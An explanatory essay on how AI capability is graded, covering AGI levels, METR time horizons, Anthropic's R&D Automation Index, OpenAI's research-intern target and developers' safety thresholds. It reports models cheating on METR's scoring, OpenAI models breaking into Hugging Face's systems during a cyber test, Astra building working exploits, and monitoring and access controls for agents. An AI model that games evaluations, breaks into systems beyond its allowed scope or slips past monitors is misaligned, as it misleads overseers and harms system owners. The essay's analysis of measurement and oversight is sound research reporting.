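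Morris and colleagues also match older definitions of AGI to their levels. The claim that 2023's language models were already AGI corresponds to Emerging. Shane Legg's description, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, corresponds to Competent, and the wording of OpenAI's charter to Exceptional. This may be the most useful part of the scale for contract negotiations, because two parties could discover before signing that their definitions are three levels apart. The matching requires interpretation, though, since the charter refers to systems that "outperform humans" and does not mention the 99th percentile.

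### The missing test

Morris and colleagues did not build a test for the scale. They left open which tasks to include, what share of them a system must pass, and whether some, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory. They wanted a "living benchmark" to which testers would keep adding tasks, since nobody can list everything a general system might do. That makes sense for research, but a system's level could then fall even though the system had not changed, which a contract would have to rule out.

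Google DeepMind took a step towards a test in March 2026. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, producing output, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight.

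Under the protocol, testers first give the system private tasks that an independent party has checked. They then give a large sample of people the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools. Finally, they calculate the percentage of those people that the system outperforms on each faculty. The result is a profile of ten percentiles with no overall level. The faculties resemble the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues score, but Burnell and colleagues add test results from a sample of people, which they say earlier efforts lacked.

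That population is a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Unlike the population in the 2023 scale, it includes people who lack the skill that a task requires. Suppose 2 per cent of the sample are lawyers, and a system scores below all of them but above everyone else on a test of legal knowledge. It would be at the 98th percentile under the new protocol, but it would not reach even Competent on the 2023 scale. Anyone who writes "90th percentile" into an agreement therefore has to say which group they mean.

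Much of the test does not exist yet. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good tests are public, so developers may have trained their models on them. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a competition to fill the gaps on Kaggle, Google's platform for data scientists. Morris and colleagues call the ability to learn new skills a prerequisite for generality, so some of the missing tests would best separate general systems from narrow ones.

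### Scales for other purposes

OpenAI's scale reads more like a product plan. Its five stages, which Bloomberg reported in July 2024, are chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations. A reasoner solves basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate, an agent can act for a user over several days, an innovator helps to invent things, and a system at the last stage does the work of a whole organisation. The stages have no percentiles, and a system need not reach them in order. For example, it might help to invent a drug before anyone would trust it to spend three days organising a conference.

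The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, made its scales for governments. It published *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* in 2025, after five years of work by more than 50 experts, and still labels it a beta version. The indicators cover nine human abilities, including language, creativity, vision and handling objects, each with its own five levels. Each level has a short description of what AI can do "accurately and consistently". Level 5 marks full human capacity, according to the European Union's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. Unlike Google DeepMind's scale, the indicators include robotics, which suits a ministry planning for builders and nurses as well as office staff.

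The OECD has since compared these levels with what different occupations require. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that the gap was smallest for office and administrative jobs. The OECD stresses that the gap measures exposure to AI and does not predict job losses.

Other researchers have tried to replace descriptions with numbers. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) has five levels, from AAI-0, for scripted office software, to AAI-4, for full AGI. A system must improve itself for at least seven consecutive days in at least one domain to reach AAI-2. The numbers make the scale easier to apply, but they measure something different from Google DeepMind's percentiles. A system could match the best human experts at every task and still not reach AAI-2 if it did not keep improving itself.

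### What "leads 26 per cent" means

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index grades work rather than AI systems. It uses an automation scale from Epoch AI to estimate how much of Anthropic's AI research and development the company's model Claude does. Epoch AI found the standard US database of occupations too broad for tracking the automation of AI research, so it made its own list of research tasks. The technology research group Envisioning counts more than sixty tasks on the list, from deciding what to study to communicating the results.

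The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, labelled "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude reached AL4 for 26 per cent of the measured work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, so around two-thirds was at AL3.

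"Leads" is easy to misread, since people who lead a project usually decide what it is for. At AL4, an engineer might ask Claude to find out why a program runs slowly, and would then check Claude's repair. At AL5, Claude itself would notice the problem, decide it was worth solving, write and test the repair, and put it into use. Anthropic said Claude did not reach AL5 in any of the work the company measured.

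Anthropic acknowledged that its own models made the ratings by examining Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that Anthropic sees a risk in using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, and that no standard method exists. On the Remote Labor Index, for example, an AI judge accepted almost three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as human evaluators did. A biased rater can still detect a trend if its bias stays the same, and a rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent is large. The increase is therefore probably more trustworthy than the 26 per cent figure itself, unless staff also changed how they write about Claude.

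Outsiders may soon be able to check the ratings. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from other organisations and give them access comparable to that of its employees. These evaluators could rate a random sample of the same records by hand and compare the results.

The absence of AL5 work is also limited reassurance, because AI research could speed up substantially before AI fully automates it. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, found that the argument in an earlier Anthropic risk report overlooked this possibility. A regulator that waited for the first work at AL5 could therefore miss much of the acceleration. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking several other quantities, including the share of research spending that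 goes to capital, and asks whether human oversight can keep pace.

AL4 requires supervision but does not specify how much, so two companies could both report 26 per cent at AL4 even if one checked the work far more carefully. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor flagged roughly 100,000 records of their activity a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. These checks were in addition to any supervision by the staff who assigned the work.

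### Who decides how autonomous a system is

The index partly measures how Anthropic chooses to work. If Anthropic told its staff to direct every step Claude takes, the share of work at AL4 would drop to almost nothing, even though the model was the same. Some of the rise since February may come from staff becoming more willing to delegate, as well as from better models.

Morris and colleagues kept autonomy off their performance scale for a similar reason. They give it six levels of its own, which describe how people and AI share a task:

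- No AI: a person does everything.
- Tool: a person controls the task and uses AI for routine parts.
- Consultant: AI does substantial work, but only when someone asks.
- Collaborator: a person and AI work as equals.
- Expert: AI drives the work, and a person gives guidance or does smaller parts.
- Agent: AI works by itself.

More capable systems make higher levels of autonomy possible, but nobody has to use those levels. Morris and colleagues point out that even when cars can drive themselves anywhere, examiners will still want learners to take their driving tests without help. Similarly, one bank could let a model only summarise loan applications for its staff, while a competitor could let the same model approve small loans by itself.

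An organisation can choose how much autonomy to give an AI system, but giving it more does not make it more competent. Morris and colleagues think the higher levels of autonomy may work well only if a system can detect when it needs help and request it. A product's design also affects what people get from it. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert, but thought it might be only Competent in practice, since most users found it hard to write good instructions.

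The word "agent" is too vague to use in a rule about AI systems. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) finds no standard definition and treats autonomy as one of five dimensions on which agents differ. OpenAI describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic emphasises that the models direct their own processes and use of tools. A company that wants to restrict agents would do better to list the actions the software may not take without approval, such as spending money or messaging customers.

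### Planning for "Exceptional AGI"

Google DeepMind has itself used one of the levels for planning, although nobody can yet test whether a system has reached it. The 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Rohin Shah and colleagues, describes how to prepare for systems up to Exceptional AGI, which the scale defines as performance at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults over a wide range of non-physical tasks. Shah and colleagues considered it plausible that developers would build such systems by 2030.

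The level helps determine what the safety research must cover. If a system does most tasks better than almost any skilled person, the staff who check its work will often be less capable than the system and may not notice problems. Shah and colleagues therefore propose methods in which AI helps people supervise AI. They also propose monitoring and access controls to limit the damage if a system turns out to have harmful aims despite its training. None of this work requires knowing exactly when a system will reach the level or having someone certify that it has, and research into supervising a system at the 99th percentile would still be useful if the system turned out to be at the 97th.

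The choice of level also fits the risks that Morris and colleagues foresaw. They associated Expert AGI with job losses and economic disruption, and expected the most extreme dangers, such as a system deceiving its operators, mainly at the two highest levels.

However, the same level could come too late as a trigger for safeguards. Morris and colleagues warn that a system might become very good at chemical engineering before it is good at ethical reasoning, and so could be dangerous while its general level was still Emerging. Developers try to address this by grading each dangerous ability separately, as OpenAI does with its "High" and "Critical" levels.

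### How far a single level can be trusted

The levels are ranked, but the steps between them are unequal. To move from Competent to Expert, a system must outperform another 40 per cent of skilled adults, but to move from Expert to Exceptional it must outperform only another 9 per cent. If ability follows a bell curve, the two steps are closer in size, at about 1.3 and 1.0 standard deviations. Neither calculation measures how much research or money a step requires, so a forecaster who sees a system spend two years at one level has no reason to expect it to spend two years at the next.

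Unequal steps also make it risky to add levels together. Suppose one AI system is two levels short of a job's requirements in language, and another is one level short in both language and vision. Each has a total gap of two levels, but the missing level in vision might make the second system useless to a surgeon. The OECD's comparison of AI with occupations includes a total gap, so a ministry using it should also look at the separate abilities.

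The highest levels are hard to measure. A random sample of 100 skilled adults has about a 37 per cent chance of containing nobody from the top 1 per cent, so testers would need far more people to locate the 99th percentile reliably. "Better than every human" is even harder to measure. Burnell and colleagues decided against using the best score in their sample as the standard because it is difficult to estimate the uncertainty of a maximum.

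The larger problem is that a system can reach different levels on different tasks. If testers gave a system 100 tasks and recorded the highest level it reached on each, it might be at least Emerging on 96, at least Competent on 78, at least Expert on 55 and at least Exceptional on 20. Its general level would depend on how many tasks it had to perform at a given level to be assigned that level overall.

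| Share of tasks required | General level |
|---|---|
| More than half | Expert |
| Three-quarters | Competent |
| Nine in ten | Emerging |
| All | None |

Morris and colleagues do not settle which row applies. They define a level by performance on "most" tasks and write that a system passing "the majority" of a benchmark can be assumed to have that level of generality. But they also expect the required share to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100, and mention 90 per cent as an example without adopting it. The imagined system could therefore be Expert AGI or Emerging AGI on the same results, depending on the share required.

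*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) has a stricter rule. A system reaches a level only if its worst result in each family of tasks, such as memory or social interaction, clears the threshold. A buyer who can't risk a hidden weakness may prefer this rule. But a single badly designed test can hold back a system that does everything else well.

Reporting a separate level for each ability only partly solves the problem of uneven performance, because a single scale can still combine several abilities. The OECD's language scale combines six dimensions, including the number of languages a system knows, its ability to reason and its ability to learn. A model that writes fluently in fifty languages but learns nothing from its users would be strong on one of these dimensions and weak on another.

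### Using levels in decisions

If OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to end their licence at "Competent AGI", they would have had a percentile and a comparison group, which the charter does not provide. The outcome would still have depended on what share of tasks the system had to pass. In the imagined case above, the licence would have ended if the requirement were three-quarters, but not if it were nine in ten.

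Levels of autonomy are easier to put into a rule because the organisation sets them. A bank can decide that AI may recommend loans but not approve them, and an auditor can check this from the software's permissions and records without measuring the AI's intelligence. The bank would still have to test the system on its own loan applications to find out whether the recommendations are good.

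## Thresholds set by the length and kind of task

Some thresholds are more specific than the scales of levels, which don't specify the tasks a system has to do, but apply more widely than a bank's trial on its own loan applications. The non-profit METR measures the length of the tasks a system can complete. OpenAI has set itself targets defined by a job, beginning with an "automated research intern".

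*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed METR's measure, the time horizon, because it was unclear what good benchmark results meant in the real world. A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. OpenAI's o3, for example, had a time horizon of about 110 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate.

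### How METR calculates a time horizon

According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete tasks as quickly as they can, and times them. They have about five years of experience on average. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person finished in an hour and another in four, METR would call it a two-hour task. For some tasks, METR has no reliable times and uses estimates instead.

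An AI agent then attempts more than a hundred tasks, six times each, generally with the same instructions and tools as the people. A program scores the results, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work.

The last step is to fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task. The curve uses the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, so the step from one hour to two counts as much as the step from eight to sixteen. It can be written as:

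P(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here P is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50 per cent time horizon, and b sets how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two figures determine the whole curve, with b at about 0.58, so anyone can calculate the time horizon it implies at higher success rates.

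| Success bar | Time horizon of Opus 4.5 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | METR |
| 80% | 27 minutes | METR |
| 90% | About 7 minutes | Calculated from the curve |
| 95% | About 2 minutes | Calculated from the curve |
| 99% | About 7 seconds | Calculated from the curve |

The last row is not meant literally. METR does not report a 99 per cent time horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. But the table shows why Marcus objects to headlines based on the 50 per cent figure in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He argues that the main problem with generative AI has been reliability, which a 50 per cent threshold doesn't address.

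METR's 50 and 80 per cent time horizons have grown at similar rates, so a researcher tracking progress could use either. The choice matters for a trigger, though, because a clause that took effect at "a time horizon of two hours" would have applied to Opus 4.5 at the 50 per cent success rate but not at 80 per cent.

A model with a 50 per cent success rate can also be reliable on some tasks and fail consistently on others. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who could identify the tasks in the first group could delegate them with some confidence, even though the model's average is poor.

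### Where the measurement runs out

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. By early 2026 it was running short of the harder ones. It estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". In May METR added a warning that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

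Cheating made matters worse. In June, METR (2026) published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from the same test runs.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

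METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. If a contract had set its threshold at a 40-hour week without saying how to count cheating, Sol would have met it under two treatments of cheating and missed it under the third. A contract could adopt METR's standard method, which counts cheating as failure. But this method can underestimate a model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it without cheating. A safety team that wants early warning might therefore prefer to consider all three estimates.

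On 20 November, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the update includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, as well as more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Whether anyone could safely give it a week-long project depends on the success rate behind that claim, as the figures for Opus 4.5 show.

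The set of tasks has changed at least twice since March 2025, and in March 2026 METR also corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its results. These are signs of a careful research group, but a company that wants to use the time horizon in an agreement has to specify the version of the tasks, the success rate and the treatment of cheating. It also has to specify what happens if METR does not test the model in question, because METR states that it has limited capacity and may skip some releases.

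### Tidy tasks and untidy work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* calls many of them contrived and argues that METR's findings are almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace office workers. It also objects that METR based its estimates of how long the tasks take humans on a small, biased sample. METR had already listed several ways in which its tasks differ from real ones. They don't involve working with or against other agents, few require economical use of a scarce resource, and few penalise mistakes.

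These are strong reasons not to read a time horizon as a forecast of unemployment. But Witkin's "almost nothing" goes too far, because a measure that is a poor guide to whole jobs can still show that one model is much better at programming than the last. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, although the time horizons were very different.

METR's human times come from paid workers who have never seen the project before, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knows the code might finish it much faster. An eight-hour time horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do what an experienced employee does in a day.

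Recent data from inside AI companies suggest that the difference can be large. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that AI agents reach 80 per cent success on real research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after he raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Claude Mythos Preview reached the same success rate on tasks of about four hours on METR's benchmark in early 2026.

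OpenAI's published success rates fit his estimate. In October, its agents succeeded on 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. If those rates lie on a curve of the kind METR uses, the agents would succeed on 80 per cent of tasks that take a person about a quarter of an hour. This is a crude calculation from two points, and it assumes the typical task was near the middle of each range.

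OpenAI estimates how long a person would have taken on the tasks its researchers choose to delegate, whereas METR times people on a fixed set of tasks, so both figures can be correct. A company would learn more from OpenAI's figures about what its own staff could delegate, but METR's are better for comparing models from different developers.

### The "automated research intern"

OpenAI's target names a role instead of an exact task length. In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of having an automated research intern by that month. It uses the term for a system that does "well-defined research tasks under human direction", some of which would take an experienced person a few days. Its next goal is to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

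Much of the evidence is about how heavily the staff use AI agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day, and the agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. Researchers were running more experiments than at any time since records began in January 2025, although OpenAI notes that they also had much more computing power. Fewer of them asked other teams for technical help, and one team stopped holding its help sessions. This evidence shows that researchers find the agents useful, but not that an agent can do what an intern does.

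The evidence on completed tasks is closer to the criterion. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but a person had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. These tasks also take at most one working day, while the criterion refers to tasks of a few days.

None of this proves the announcement wrong, because the definition allows for human direction, but it sets no limit on the amount. An intern who needed help every ten minutes would be a burden, but would still be working "under human direction", as would a good intern who needed help once a day. The definition also sets no success rate, so a handful of completed multi-day tasks might satisfy it. OpenAI wrote the criterion, chose the measurements and announced the result. To its credit, it called those measurements preliminary and published enough of them for outsiders to object.

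A November update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported that agents working on their own succeeded on 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23 per cent in March, and on 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13 per cent. The results varied widely by type of work. The first three rows below come from a detailed breakdown of tasks, and the other three from broader categories that TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports.

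| Type of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of a model | 79% |
| Launching the training of a model | 35% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |

Based on this table, a research manager might let an agent watch a training run overnight but have an engineer check any code it writes for the systems that serve customers. The job title "intern" is less useful for such decisions because it covers both kinds of work without distinguishing between them.

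Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) also describes the update's evidence on where ideas come from. The researchers who worked on the first stage of training GPT-6 Astra credited people with all the central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's programming assistant, Codex. One said that his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Others complained that the agents lack "research taste" and produce poor work that needs close review. Even so, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. That is impressive for a tool, but it doesn't show that the tool could do the engineer's job alone.

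### Engineering without the research

In July 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, by the independent researchers Kirgis and colleagues (2026), tested what happens when the task is less well defined. The researchers gave AI agents the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have found the answers online. The people who wrote the two papers then graded the results. Kirgis and colleagues call this procedure a shadow evaluation.

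The agents completed all the engineering without human help. But they made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the original authors rejected both results. The agents would have received full marks on a test that scored only working code.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders were not neutral. They had already answered the question in their own way, which may have made them less receptive to a different approach. But few people could have been better qualified to notice a convincing but wrong result. Kirgis and colleagues chose this method because they consider ordinary peer review overstretched and partly a matter of luck. The agents were a generation older than Astra, so the study doesn't show what current systems would do.

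METR's November update suggests the weakness remains. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who argued jointly with Narayanan that AGI is not a milestone, welcomed METR's more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

OpenAI's claim and the July study are compatible, because an intern carries out tasks that someone else has defined, while the study tested whether agents could answer a question for which nobody had defined the tasks. The difference matters to a laboratory that sees an "automated research intern" as a step towards replacing researchers. Even if agents could do the engineering, the laboratory would still need senior staff to decide what to build.

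### Partial credit and finished work

The same work can also score very differently depending on whether a test gives partial credit. Suppose two systems each attempt 100 assignments with ten requirements each. The first meets nine requirements on every assignment. The second completes 60 assignments perfectly and produces nothing usable on the other 40.

| | Partial credit | Fully completed |
|---|---|---|
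| First system | 90% | 0% |
| Second system | 60% | 60% |

Each system scores higher under one of the scoring rules. A solicitor who reads every draft might prefer the first system if the missing requirement is easy to find. A company that sends documents to customers without checking them could not use the first system, and could use the second only if it could identify the 40 failures.

IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports that OpenAI used several scoring rules when it launched Astra in November. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of assignments with several steps, OpenAI reported that Astra's partial-credit score was 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2's. The leaderboard had excluded nine of the 122 tasks for Fable 5.2, so the two scores did not cover quite the same work. On a test of legal work, a submission passes only if it meets every requirement,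 and an invented citation reduces its score to zero. OpenAI says Astra passed at more than twice Fable 5.2's rate. The two results cannot be converted into each other, and Astra's lead looks small on the first test but large on the second.

On a third test, which uses real spreadsheets and reports, Astra answered 62.5 per cent of the questions correctly on all five attempts. Its average on a single attempt could have been anywhere from 62.5 per cent, if it always got the remaining questions wrong, to 92.5 per cent, if it got each of them right four times out of five. The five-attempt figure measures consistency, but an analyst who asks a question once and trusts the answer is affected by the average.

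A contract that says "completes 80 per cent of tasks" should therefore state whether a nearly finished task counts and how many attempts the system gets. A buyer comparing products needs the same information. The meaning of Astra's earlier score of 72.6 per cent on a test of operating a computer, for instance, depends on whether it counted only finished tasks or included credit for half-finished ones.

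### From tasks to a whole job

Failure on tasks is good evidence that a system would do badly in a job, since a system that can't write code will not make a good programmer. Success on tasks is much weaker evidence that it would do well, because jobs also involve deciding what needs doing, noticing when a request makes no sense and keeping track of projects for months. Lee adds that goals may change during a project and that people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good.

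Jobs also involve repeated tasks, which makes ordinary success rates look worse. An employee who does 20 short tasks a day with 80 per cent success gets four wrong. This may be tolerable if a colleague notices the errors and can fix them quickly. However, TechRadar reports that work by OpenAI's agents can look finished and still need substantial correction. Finding the errors may then take longer than fixing them.

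Anthropic is an example of how gains on tasks shrink at the level of a company. In informal polls, its employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR, which had access to internal data from August to October, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because one person's speed does not translate into the speed of a whole company. Staff told METR that they used the models mainly as assistants. The public cannot fully check METR's estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful.

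A general score can help an organisation choose which models to try. But Hong found that even the models that led Epoch AI's index fell short on Epoch AI's own work, so an organisation also needs to test a model on its own tasks before giving it a job.

The choice of tasks is the easiest part of such a test to get wrong. OpenAI warned that some of the rise in its agents' success may come from changes in which tasks researchers chose to delegate. Enthusiastic employees who pick the tasks for a trial will probably choose ones that suit the system. A random sample from last year's work would include dull, badly explained and impossible tasks in their real proportions. The system should have the tools and permissions it would have in daily use, and the testers should record every intervention and the time people spend checking. Whoever normally approves the work should judge it without knowing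 whether a person or a machine produced it.

The sample also has to be large enough to show the reliability the job requires. If a system completes 59 randomly chosen tasks without a failure, the organisation can be 95 per cent confident that the system's failure rate is below 5 per cent. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1 per cent, the organisation would need to see 299 tasks without a failure. A bank can draw on thousands of old loan applications, but a small law firm may never have 299 comparable cases and might do better to keep a person responsible for approving the work.

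The test should also include costs, which a time horizon leaves out. METR has proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper only below that budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors spent very roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed, and the six models METR tested had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300. The weakest models were not cheaper than a person at any budget.

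Many organisations will want to know something more modest, such as whether their staff do better with a new system than with the old one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) offers a design they could copy. METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and asked everyone to speed up the same program for training a model. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to reach the result that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight hours, a speed-up of about 1.8 times, though this was a pilot with a single task. Random assignment prevents the best employees from all choosing the newer tool, which would make it look better than it is. A company would need to repeat the exercise with several of its own tasks, and to have some people work without AI if it wanted to know how much either model helped.

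## Capability thresholds in safety frameworks and law

A trial on a company's own work shows whether a system is useful to that company, but a developer worried about misuse needs to know what the system could do for its most dangerous users, or by itself if it escaped control. For this purpose, AI companies have mostly adopted if-then commitments rather than relying on the concept of AGI. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, Karnofsky gives their form as "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place", with deployment delayed if needed. He describes the aim as preparing for catastrophic risks without unnecessarily slowing down new technology.

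A capability threshold is a stated level of one specific ability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers that have published safety frameworks, including Meta, Amazon and the chipmaker Nvidia, and lists such thresholds among the frameworks' common elements.

An organisation can apply an if-then commitment without deciding whether a model is AGI or how to combine its scores on different abilities. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon needs safeguards even if it cannot remember previous conversations.

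### How developers word their thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels. A "High" model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A "Critical" model could create a new kind of threat, so OpenAI needs safeguards while developing it. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

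Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) pairs each threshold with the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt and those it recommends for the whole industry. The table summarises both companies' thresholds, and italics mark the words that still require judgement.

| Area | OpenAI: High | OpenAI: Critical | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | Automates attacks on "*reasonably* hardened targets", or finds and exploits "*operationally relevant*" flaws | Exploits unknown flaws of every severity in "*many* hardened" critical systems, or carries out "*novel* strategies" given only a goal | No separate threshold |
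| Biological or chemical weapons | Gives novices "*meaningful* counterfactual assistance" with known threats | Helps an expert create a "*highly dangerous* novel threat vector", or makes a biological threat without human intervention | Can "*significantly* help" people with basic training, or "*functionally substitute*" for rare experts in developing new weapons |
| AI research | Is worth a "*highly performant*" mid-career engineer to every researcher | Is a "*superhuman*" research scientist, or makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months | Could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or brings "*dramatic* acceleration" |

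Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels". In the September 2025 wording, the cyber and weapons levels depended on whether a model gave attackers enough help to increase expected harm on a severe scale. This test is closer to what people care about than a list of technical feats, but harder to apply, because someone has to estimate how many attackers there are and what they would do with the help. The AI research levels depended on whether a model could substantially accelerate progress or automate a whole research team at comparable cost. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, reorganised these categories. It also added "tracked capability levels" in some areas, according to a post that the company later updated (Google DeepMind, 2025).

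Anthropic narrows some of the vague terms in footnotes, which explain that the rare experts might number in the hundreds and that a well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. Anthropic and OpenAI also fix the date of comparison. OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. If each new model were instead compared with the one before it, the improvement might always be too small to cross the threshold.

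The AI research thresholds differ more than their similar wording suggests. A developer whose models made progress three times as fast for half a year might meet Anthropic's test, which requires a doubling, but would not meet OpenAI's, which requires a fivefold speed-up. OpenAI's High threshold for research may be easier to reach. Nearly all the researchers in its November survey preferred the newest model to a mid-career engineer, which is close to the comparison in the framework, although a preference does not measure what the model contributes.

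### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI took precautions as its models approached its High threshold for cyber capability. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27 per cent in August 2025 on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems. By November, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent. OpenAI began to plan as if every new model could reach High, and in February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as though it had, as a precaution.

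Six months later it was in the same position with the next level up, Critical. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level. It restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and monitored the model whenever it acted as an agent. It also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter rules.

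OpenAI had another reason for caution besides the threshold, because in July other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response to both events. The company stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold, and estimated that the new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored. The record doesn't show how much OpenAI would have slowed down for the threshold alone.

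On 1 September, OpenAI declared Astra its first Critical model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have learned about those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. OpenAI also worked with experts to test Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra found new flaws in both and turned them into working attacks, one of which took over a computer when the browser opened a file.

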